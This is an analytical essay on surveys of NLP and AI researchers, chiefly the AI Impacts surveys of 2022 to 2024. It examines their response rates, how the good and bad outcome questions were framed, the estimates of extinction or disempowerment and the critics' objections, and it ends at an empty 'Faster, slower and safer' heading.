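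People also tend to agree with any statement a survey presents. Michael and colleagues considered giving some respondents a reversed version of each statement to measure this tendency, but decided that doing so would complicate the analysis. The tendency can't have dominated the answers, because the same respondents overwhelmingly rejected the statement about scaling. But nobody knows how many would have agreed that NLP's net impact had been negative.

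### Why a field might judge itself kindly

NLP researchers have an obvious interest in believing that NLP does good. Their salaries and reputations depend on the field, and anyone who concluded that it was harmful would have to consider whether to keep working in it. Michael and colleagues describe the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", meaning that respondents may have answered partly to show which camp they belonged to.

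Self-selection would produce the same result even if every respondent were honest. People who expect a field to do harm are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. Anyone who left NLP in 2018 over worries about surveillance would have had no recent papers by 2022, and so would not have been in the target population. High approval is therefore likely among the people who remain in almost any field, whether or not the field deserves it.

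The survey has some evidence of this sort of pattern, since people in industry were much less likely than academics to think that private companies, including their own employers, had too much influence. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, a survey of 303 researchers from several fields. Those whose goal was to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to consider current language models intelligent. In both cases it is unclear whether the opinion came before the job or goal. Working for a company may make people think better of companies, or people who distrust companies may stay at universities.

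However, two-thirds of the respondents also thought that most of the field's published research was of dubious scientific value. This makes it a little harder to dismiss the 89% as mere loyalty. It is only a little harder because respondents who called most research dubious were presumably thinking of other people's work, and that is easier than saying that one's own career has made the world worse. NLP researchers also know more than most people about what their tools can do and who uses them. Their approval is some evidence that the field had done good by 2022, but much weaker evidence than the same figure would be from equally knowledgeable people with nothing at stake.

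### Since ChatGPT

Respondents answered the survey about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When they judged NLP's past impact, the field's best-known products were tools such as machine translation and search, and few people outside the field had used its largest models. In the conference version of the paper, published in July 2023, Michael and colleagues noted that opinions about scaling and general intelligence might have changed since the survey.

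Nobody appears to have asked NLP researchers about the same impact statements again. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which reports a survey on a narrower topic, lists recent surveys of the NLP community with between 135 and 327 respondents. The largest is the Metasurvey.

In the 2022 Metasurvey, respondents split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. In a later survey, for which Højer and colleagues collected answers between November 2024 and January 2025, only about a third of respondents ticked language understanding as something current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues treat this as a change of opinion, but their question was about existing systems rather than possible ones, it went to a wider mix of fields, and respondents who left the box unticked did not necessarily believe that current systems understand language.

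The closest later question about impact was in University College London's summer 2024 survey. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of its AI researchers saw more benefits than risks, 9% saw more risks and 33% thought the two roughly equal. The 54% isn't directly comparable with the Metasurvey's 87%, because the Metasurvey had no middle option. Among the London respondents who saw more of one than the other, 86% saw more benefits.

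## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors: are good outcomes likelier than bad?

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed authors from across AI, not just NLP. It asked how things would turn out for humanity if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of those who answered, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

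Grace and colleagues released the results as a preprint in January 2024. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025.

### How AI Impacts ran the survey

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of the survey's six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses did not work, which left 18,459. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. The other 2,778 answered at least one question, for a response rate of 15%.

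According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tested payment by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. Substantially more people in the paid group replied, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those it had first told they would not be paid. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 worked out to nearly $190 an hour. The team hoped the payment would attract people with no particular interest in the subject.

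Most questions went to random subsets of respondents. For example, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour, and each respondent estimated dates for only four of 39 narrower tasks.

The five-outcome question went to everyone, and it was the only one respondents could not skip. A total of 2,704 people answered it. Because it was compulsory, people with no opinion had to enter something. Someone who had never thought about the matter might type 20% five times and so appear to give an extremely bad outcome a 20% chance.

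### The question and the answers

Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five options for how positive or negative its "overall impact" on humanity would be "in the long run". AI Impacts gave an example for each of the two extremes but didn't define the three middle options.

| Kind of impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
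| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

On average, respondents gave good outcomes 52%, bad outcomes 27% and a neutral outcome 21%.

The means and medians are close together for the three middle outcomes and far apart for the extremes. The mean probability of an extremely good outcome was 23%, but the median was 10%, so a minority must have given it very high probabilities. Quoting the mean makes researchers sound much more hopeful about this outcome than quoting the median does.

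The answers for an extremely bad outcome are similarly lopsided. Based on the shares Grace and colleagues report, about 42% of respondents gave it less than a 5% chance, 20% at least 5% but less than 10%, 28% at least 10% but less than 25%, and 10% gave it 25% or more. That last group accounts for at least 2.5 percentage points of the 9% average.

Grace and colleagues charted 800 randomly chosen answers as vertical bars, arranged from most hopeful to most fearful. The answers range from almost certain of a good outcome to almost certain of a bad one, with no obvious gap dividing respondents into two camps. Most respondents also had mixed expectations, with 64% giving some probability to both extremes. The remaining 36% gave at least one extreme a 0% chance, which is a very confident answer about the long-run effects of a technology that did not exist.

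Respondents' forecasts were less extreme than in 2022. The average probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The medians for the three middle outcomes each rose by five percentage points. The shift is a little surprising, since ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers came out between the two surveys.

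The fall may be smaller than it looks, because many 2022 respondents skipped this question, and they may have been less worried than those who answered it. Answers to the separate extinction questions, asked in both years, barely changed. The four added venues are a less likely cause, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues, held very similar opinions to the full sample.

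### Net optimists and net pessimists

A net optimist gives the two good outcomes more total probability than the two bad ones, ignoring the neutral outcome. Someone who answers 40% good, 35% neutral and 25% bad is a net optimist, even though she gives a good outcome less than a 50% chance. So the 68% doesn't mean that two-thirds of researchers think advanced AI will probably be good.

The other 32% includes people who gave good and bad outcomes equal total probability, such as anyone who entered 20% for each of the five outcomes, so not everyone in that group is a net pessimist.

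Among net optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least that chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts took this to mean there are "few confident optimists or pessimists".

Saying that few of the optimists were confident seems too strong. Of the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 52% gave it less. The second group is about 35% of the whole sample, and it would be reasonable to call many of them confident. The first group is about 33%. The 68% figure therefore combines two groups of about the same size and doesn't show the difference between them.

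Overall, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most of these respondents (57%) were net optimists, since net optimists with that view were 33% of the whole sample. Respondents who were not net optimists were more likely to give at least 5% (about 78% did), but there were fewer than half as many of them as net optimists.

### Differences between groups

Grace and colleagues compared respondents in universities with those in industry, and also compared respondents by the region where they took their first degree. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every group. The groups differed more in how hopeful they were. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave medians of 15% for an extremely good outcome and 10% for an on balance bad one, while those who had studied in North America gave 10% and 15%. The median for an extremely good outcome was about 13%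 in industry and about 10% in universities. This gap is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if people think well of what their employers sell.

Two groups can have the same median even when their views differ, because so many people choose 5% or 10%. For example, women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men did, whether good or bad.

Grace and colleagues also conclude that seniority had little effect on expectations of an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% for everyone. The conclusion fits experience less well, as the share was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. The decline is modest, and few respondents may have had twenty years' experience, but veterans do seem to have been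 somewhat less worried.

The paper's most striking comparison, about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, is probably a mistake.

| Share giving more than 10% to an outcome, as published | Little thought (621 people) | A lot of thought (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% |

These figures conflict with other results in the same paper, though taken alone they would mean that people who think hard about advanced AI become far more frightened of it. That group's median for an extremely bad outcome is 5%, but it would have to be above 10% if 71% of them had answered more than 10%. In the whole sample, 38% gave 10% or more. If 71% of the thoughtful group and 34% of the other group gave more than 10%, those two groups would account for nearly all of that 38%. Almost none of the 970 or so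 people in between, who had mostly given the subject a moderate amount of thought, could then have given 10% or more.

The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two figures for the thoughtful group, and that the shares are of people who gave at least 10%. In that case, 71% of thoughtful respondents gave at least 10% to an extremely good outcome and 41% to an extremely bad one, compared with 68% and 34% of the others. Those figures would fit the medians, the 38% total, and a later description by AI Impacts, which said people who had thought more about the subject gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers" for the risk.

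If so, people who think more about advanced AI give slightly higher probabilities to both extremes, and there is no sign that thinking about it turns optimists into pessimists. Even the published figures could not have shown that it does, since, as Grace and colleagues point out, people may think about the subject a lot because they were already concerned.

### Likelier to be good, but a bad bet

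Suppose a respondent assigns 30% to extremely good outcomes, 40% to on balance good, 15% to neutral, 10% to on balance bad and 5% to extremely bad. She gives good outcomes 70% in total and bad ones 15%, so she is a net optimist.

Whether she should welcome HLMI depends on how she scores the outcomes, as with the computer-vision researcher imagined earlier. The table shows her expected value (the probability-weighted total) for two calculations that differ only in the score for the worst outcome.

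| Outcome | Probability | Score | Contribution | Score, much worse extinction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | +10 | +3.0 | +10 | +3.0 |
| On balance good | 40% | +1 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Neutral | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 10% | −1 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Extremely bad | 5% | −10 | −0.5 | −1,000 | −50.0 |
| Total | 100% | | +2.8 | | −46.7 |

Her expected value for HLMI is positive with the milder score and far below zero with the harsher one. The first four outcomes contribute +3.3, so her total turns negative once she scores the worst outcome below −66 (3.3 divided by 0.05).

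The same calculation works for the whole sample if everyone uses the same scores, because the average of their totals then equals the total for the average probabilities. With the milder scores, that total is about +1.5. It turns negative once the worst outcome scores below about −27, which is a little under three times as bad as the best outcome is good. In the example, extinction would have to score even lower to make the total negative.

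If the worst outcome is scored low enough, most respondents' own probabilities give HLMI a negative total, even though 68% of respondents are net optimists. Someone who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance has 95% left, which contributes at most +9.5, even if all of it goes to the best outcome. A score of −190 for the worst outcome cancels that exactly. With any score below −190, the total is negative for everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, and they were 58% of the sample.

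Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might think a score of −1,000 absurd, because it rates extinction a hundred times as bad as flourishing is good. Someone who counts all the people who would otherwise have lived could find it natural, because extinction takes away their whole lives, while flourishing only improves lives they would have had anyway. But if flourishing meant vastly more people living vastly better lives, the best outcome might deserve +1,000 as well, which would put the respondent in the example back at about +250. Researchers disagree about these value judgments as much as other people do, and expertise in machine learning doesn't settle them.

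The label can also mislead in the other direction. Someone might answer 20% extremely good, 15% on balance good, 25% neutral, 35% on balance bad and 5% extremely bad. He is a net pessimist, because he gives bad outcomes 40% and good ones 35%. But his total with the milder scores is +1.3, because his 20% chance of an extremely good future outweighs his 35% chance of one that is bad on balance.

Respondents gave only probabilities, so Grace and colleagues had to choose their own weights to order their 800 bars by optimism. The 68% is evidence that most respondents think a world with HLMI is more likely to turn out well than badly, but not that they think HLMI is "net positive" in the sense of being worth the risk.

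Two other questions came closer to asking what respondents wanted. AI Impacts asked 675 of them what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 38% chose faster than the current pace, 35% chose slower and 27% chose no change. The small lead for "faster" suggests that net optimism doesn't mean enthusiasm for building HLMI as soon as possible. Of the 1,329 people asked about safety research, 70% thought society should give it a higher priority. This is consistent with optimism, since people can expect a good outcome partly because they expect others to work for it.

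### Assuming that HLMI exists

Every answer to the five-outcome question is conditional on HLMI existing. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly if it did. She enters 10%, but her actual forecast is a 5% chance of an HLMI catastrophe. Her probabilities of good outcomes are halved in the same way, so the condition doesn't affect whether she is a net optimist.

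Respondents also disagreed widely about when this world might arrive. Grace and colleagues combined their forecasts into a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, although the two milestones should nearly coincide.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed these dates and pooled the two milestones, which gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. Individual forecasts varied widely. For the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 1% to 60%. Respondents may therefore have been judging the effects of a technology they expected at very different times, from within their own careers to several generations later.

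*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which AI Impacts published in December 2024, dealt only with timing. Adamczewski explicitly set aside the question about good and bad impacts, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor corrects the 68%. One of its recommendations, to show the spread of answers instead of a single summary figure, also applies to the five-outcome question. Readers can do this themselves because AI Impacts has made the anonymised answers public. The reanalysis also announced open-source code for analysing the data.

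The question leaves out AI's effects before HLMI arrives, so a researcher could think that chatbots and recommendation systems had made the world worse and still expect HLMI to cure most diseases. Separately, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and here they sounded much gloomier. 86% thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% said so of AI worsening economic inequality. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't separate these reasons. Respondents also had no matching list of benefits to rate, so these results can't show whether they expected the next thirty years to be good or bad overall.

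## The 2023 survey's extinction questions: wording, framing and dispute

At the end of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about extinction more directly than in the five-outcome question, and without telling respondents to assume that HLMI exists. Each respondent got one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third.

Every version of the question began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. Grace and colleagues report these results.

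| Version | Cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Together the versions drew 2,637 answers, so the complaint about small subsamples in 2022 doesn't carry over to 2023.

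The paper defines the shares in the last column inconsistently, as people who gave "greater than 10%" in the text but 10% or higher in the chart. The chart must be right, because if 51% of people had answered the loss-of-control version with more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

A minority of very high answers again pulled the means far above the medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the public data for the general version and found that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median estimate was 10%, with the middle 90% ranging only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk could easily conclude that researchers agree on a figure.

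Median answers to the extinction questions varied a little between groups. The median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. It was 5% both for respondents in universities and for those in industry. Among those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines it was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little.

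### Are the answers consistent?

If AI causes human extinction within the next 100 years, it also causes it at some point. So nobody can consistently give the 100-year version of the question a higher probability than the version with no time limit. The two probabilities can be equal if all of the risk falls within the century.

The answers are consistent with this rule. The medians are the same, and the 100-year version has a lower mean and a smaller share of people who answered 10% or more. Chance could explain the 1.8-point gap between the means, but it would not often produce a six-point gap between the shares. Each person saw only one version, so the comparison can test the consistency of the sample as a whole but not of any individual.

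If the mean answers are taken at face value, about nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next 100 years. That is plausible if the danger comes mainly when very capable machines first arrive. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a forum post about the results, thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

In 2023, as in 2022, the loss-of-control version got higher answers than the general one, even though the general one includes it. Chance was a reasonable explanation in 2022 but is not a good one for 2023, when each version got at least four times as many answers and the gap of 3.2 points between the means was more than two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). Naming a cause seems to raise people's estimates, but by less than the doubled median suggests, since the share giving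 10% or more was 47% for the general version and 51% for the loss-of-control one.

The 100-year and loss-of-control versions of the question each describe part of what the general version covers. AI Impacts argues in its methods FAQ that if the medians for these parts are at least 5%, the whole group must put the general risk at 5% or more. But by the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median implies that the group puts the general risk at 10% or more, and the people who were asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%. The argument works only if people answer the versions consistently, and they didn't. The general version's own median is better evidence for "at least 5%".

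There is a larger inconsistency between the extinction questions and the five-outcome question. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9%, but gave extinction or disempowerment an average of 16.2% on the general version. The 9% should be the higher figure, because the "extremely bad" category includes extinction and any other extremely bad outcome, and the question assumes that HLMI exists, which should, if anything, make an AI catastrophe more likely. Differences between samples can't explain much of the gap, because nearly everyone answered both the five-outcome question and some version of the extinction question.

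Grace and colleagues describe the two sets of answers as close, but only the medians are; the means are not. Some respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by AI weaker than HLMI. Others may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, and the forum commenter suggested that some people might welcome it. A simpler explanation is the question format, since respondents dividing 100% among five outcomes had to take probability from the others to give more to the worst one, while those entering a single number did not.

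### What "or disempowerment" covers

AI Impacts made the question broader than extinction to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if people are still alive. For example, machines might run every government and company, while people live comfortably but can never again change anything important. A thirty-year dictatorship propped up by AI would not count, because it would not be permanent. Mass unemployment would not count either, unless it left people permanently powerless.

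Other cases are harder to classify. If a few people used obedient AI to rule everyone else forever, almost all humans would lose their power, but the species arguably wouldn't, since some humans would still be in charge. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether that was "disempowerment of the human species".

Reports that mention only extinction are wrong, because the question also covers permanent disempowerment. A respondent who gives extinction a 2% chance and permanent disempowerment an 8% chance should enter 10%. A headline that reported this as a 10% chance of extinction would multiply her estimate by five. AI Impacts never asked for the probability of extinction alone, so it can't be recovered from the published data. But a person's probability for extinction alone can't be higher than the number she entered, so the median on the general version of the question is at most 5%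 for extinction alone and could be much lower.

AI Impacts thinks there is some evidence that researchers would give a lower probability to extinction alone than to extinction or disempowerment. Several respondents described outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. AI Impacts also warns in its FAQ that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind from "disempowerment". For example, "extinction" might make readers picture an engineered plague, while "disempowerment" might make them picture people gradually handing decisions to machines, which would take different policies to prevent.

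Gizmodo reported that AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. This omits disempowerment and mixes two versions of the question. The 5% comes from the general version, while the version that mentioned loss of control had a median of 10%.

The survey's organisers have encouraged the shorthand "extinction". Grace and colleagues put these results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" In a post about the previous round, Grace (2022) called the outcome both "x-risk" and "extinction" in the same sentence, and a reader asked her to pick one. A short, accurate summary would be that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

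### Two dates for nearly the same milestone

The survey's forecasts of when machines will match people are another test of how much wording matters. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour should arrive at nearly the same time, yet in every round respondents have put them more than 50 years apart. The table shows the year by which the averaged forecasts give each a 50% chance. The last row comes from Portfolio.

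| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation has narrowed since 2022, but this doesn't mean that respondents have become more consistent. In 2023, forecasts put HLMI 24 years away and full automation 93 years away. In December 2024, the figures were 18 and 74 years. The gap shrank because both dates moved closer, and full automation was still about four times as distant as HLMI.

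Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the answers about "every task" and "every occupation". The survey assigned the two milestones at random, so the cause must be something in the questions. Respondents may have been influenced by the questions about particular jobs that came just before the one on full automation. The wording may also matter, if "every occupation" makes people think of whole careers, with all their responsibilities, while "every task" makes them think of a list of things a machine might do.

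Sarma and colleagues also cite the gap as evidence of framing effects. But they quote a definition of HLMI that requires machines only to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is closer to the one Müller and Bostrom used. Under that definition, the two milestones would be quite different events, and a long gap would be reasonable. The gap is surprising because the definition respondents saw was so demanding.

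The two formats of the HLMI question provide a cleaner test of framing. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, so changing only the form of the question doubled the estimate.

The extinction answers have an advantage over these dates because a median probability needs no curve. As Adamczewski explains, analysts have to make several judgement calls when they fit curves to the date forecasts and combine them. But the median can still depend on the form of the question, and AI Impacts has tested this less thoroughly than its three versions of the extinction question might suggest. The versions vary the cause or the time limit, but they all contain the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment and ask for a percentage. The average answer was nearly twice as high on the extinction questions as on the five-outcome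 question, which has a different format.

Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study that Grace's team discusses. They gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. The effect might be far smaller for AI researchers, who have more practice with numbers. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a random half of its next sample.

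The disagreement about dates also makes the 100-year version harder to interpret. The 100 years from 2023 include 76 years with machines that can do all human work if such machines first exist in 2047, but only seven if they first exist in 2116. The same sample gave both dates, depending on the question, so it is unclear which timeline people had in mind when they estimated the risk for the century.

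The exact figures are therefore too unreliable to treat 5% as meaningfully different from 8%, or to base a calculation on the 16.2% mean. The broader finding, that many AI researchers don't consider the risk negligible, holds under every wording AI Impacts has tried. It would be in doubt only if something like the lightning effect applied to AI researchers too.

### Does the question invite a number above zero?

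In January 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined an invitation to take it after reading the questions. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected that some questions asked respondents to assume HLMI would exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

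A related worry is that people unused to very small probabilities may type 5% when they mean "extremely unlikely". AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. It also asks what the many answers of 10% and 50% could mean if 5% stood for something tiny.

This is a good reply as far as people with a tiny probability in mind are concerned. Respondents could and did give very low answers. At least one in twenty answered 0% on the general version, going by Kauk's figures, and in December 2024 the lower quartile was 1%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

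This argument is less convincing for people who had no number in mind until the survey asked for one. They might choose 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might as readily have chosen 0.5%. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, which would be odd if 5% were a mistake that people correct after more thought. This supports the 5% figure a little, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to think about it.

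Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI applies to the five-outcome question but not to the extinction questions, which don't make that assumption. The extinction questions also produced higher averages, so the assumption can't be what made the results alarming.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The loss-of-control version of the question comes closest to specifying this, and it drew higher estimates than the general version, so adding a mechanism might have made the results more alarming. But van Erven is right that a probability alone gives policymakers little idea of what to prevent.

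Dietterich's decision to decline raises a different problem. If others like him looked at the questions and left, the remaining respondents would be more worried than researchers overall. AI Impacts says this could have had only a small effect, since about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most three pages, with extinction mentioned only on the third. If all 492 of them would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more on the general version would fall from 47% to about 40%, a noticeable change that would still leave a large minority with serious concerns.

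AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of very advanced AI, and their median answer was still 5%. This is its best evidence against the idea that the result came from people already committed to worrying about AI, but it doesn't rule out that sceptics chose not to respond.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She correctly suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, but those who did were about as worried as everyone else. Mitchell also criticised the survey for not recruiting from the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers there often care more about present harms than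 about extinction, so including them might have lowered the estimates.

### Are AI researchers any good at predicting this?

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and most spent too little time on the survey to do one. The median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the entire survey, in which the extinction question was one of many, and respondents didn't have to give reasons for their answers.

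AI Impacts largely concedes the point, writing in its FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Grace and colleagues also treat the framing effects and the wide disagreement as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, but they argue that the answers are still worth having, for two reasons.

People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey shows that this is false, whether or not the respondents are good forecasters. If a chemical company said that none of its engineers thought a plant might explode, and half of them privately gave it a 5% chance, the public would want to know, even if the engineers had never studied explosions.

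The other reason is that governments have to guess about the future whatever they do. A decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on someone's estimate of its benefits and harms, and AI Impacts would rather use the guesses of many well-informed people than those of whoever is in charge. This reason is weaker because it doesn't explain why AI researchers should be the ones guessing. People with a record of accurate forecasting are an obvious alternative, and so are specialists in particular dangers such as engineered viruses.

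Dietterich and AI Impacts are closer than the article's headline suggests. Dietterich wanted funding for research to assess each risk and benefit carefully. AI Impacts says its rough estimates are often a reason to do more dedicated analysis urgently, rather than to act on the exact numbers.

### Do the funders matter?

Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the project's funders. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Some researchers suspected that this had influenced the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its focus on existential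 risk at the expense of other problems.

Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views were more varied than people think. In the FAQ, she says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on this and then feel obliged to reintroduce bias.

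This is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI Impacts slants its results in return for money. Critics can also check the results themselves, since the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers and the questions, most of which date from 2016.

Funders can influence research without anyone behaving dishonestly. If people who worry about extinction are happy to pay for surveys about it, those surveys will be easy to fund, and others may not be. Grace shares the worry to some extent. When a reporter asked whether the 5% figure was good or bad news, she called it "totally bad news", according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). An organiser with this worry can still write fair questions, but it may affect which questions she thinks of asking.

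The 2023 survey looks somewhat lopsided because AI Impacts asked three stand-alone questions about the probability of a permanent catastrophe and none about the probability of an equally permanent and dramatic improvement in human life. Respondents could give a probability for such an improvement only in the five-outcome question, where their answers had to add up to 100%. The average for the worst outcome was much higher when respondents considered it alone, and the same might be true of the best one.

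## The survey taken in December 2024: higher risk estimates, fewer replies

AI Impacts ran its survey for the fourth time in December 2024. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. But only 10% of the people invited replied, the lowest share in the series, and the results did not come out until September 2026.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the six venues used in the previous round. It got 2,052 replies. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580, 43% fewer than in 2023.

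Nearly a quarter of the replies came from people invited by mistake, so the response rate among genuine authors is a little uncertain. It was still about 10% if such people were equally common among those who didn't reply, but 8% if everyone who didn't reply was a genuine author.

Of the 1,580 respondents, 94% answered one of the three versions of the question about extinction, almost the same share as in 2023. The table compares the two rounds. Its 2023 figures for all versions combined are weighted averages of the results for each version.

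| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general version | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general version | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Mean, all versions | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Gave 10% or more, all versions | 47% | 51% |

In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more, which is about half of those who put it at 10% or more.

### How the median doubled

The median doubled, but the share of people answering 10% or more rose by only about four percentage points. So many answers are exactly 5% or 10% that a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other, as with the two extinction questions of 2022.

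Suppose 100 people answer a survey, and 51 say 5% or less while 49 say 10% or more. Many of the answers are exactly 5% or 10%. The median is 5%. If two people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, even though the other 98 answers are the same and the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version gave 10% or more, so the real answers were already close to this tipping point. If another three or four people in every hundred had done so, the median would have doubled to 10%. The 5% that journalists quoted from the 2023 round was therefore as sensitive to a small shift in answers as the 10% from the 2024 round.

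The mean is a better guide to how much the answers changed. On the general version it rose by 2.1 points, or about 13% of its earlier value. Kauk calculated that the 2023 answers had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 23 points. If the 2024 answers were equally spread out, and half the respondents saw the general version, as in 2023, the rise is about two standard errors, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. The increase in the share answering 10% or more is harder to attribute to chance, because it includes answers to all three versions and therefore more people.

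People moving from 5% to 10% can't account for most of the rise in the mean. If four in every hundred respondents made that change, the mean would rise by only 0.2 points. Some respondents must have given much higher answers than those in 2023, or many must have given slightly higher ones. For example, four in every hundred answering 55% instead of 5% would add two points.

The two rounds did not have the same respondents, so the estimates could have risen without anyone becoming more worried, if worried people were a little more likely to reply in 2024 than in 2023. Suppose the 2023 figure was accurate and opinion then did not change, with 47% of those invited putting the risk at 10% or more. The 2024 result would follow if about 11% of that group replied and a little over 9% of everyone else did. A difference that small would be very hard to notice. Comparing the answers of people who took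 part in both rounds would better test whether researchers had changed their minds.

The evidence slightly favours a small rise in concern over no change, and it does not support the idea that researchers became twice as worried.

Portfolio's account has no results for the five-outcome question, so the newest figure for net optimists is still the 68% from 2023. The rise in extinction estimates doesn't show that this share has fallen, because answers to the two kinds of question moved separately between 2022 and 2023.

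### Faster, slower and safer

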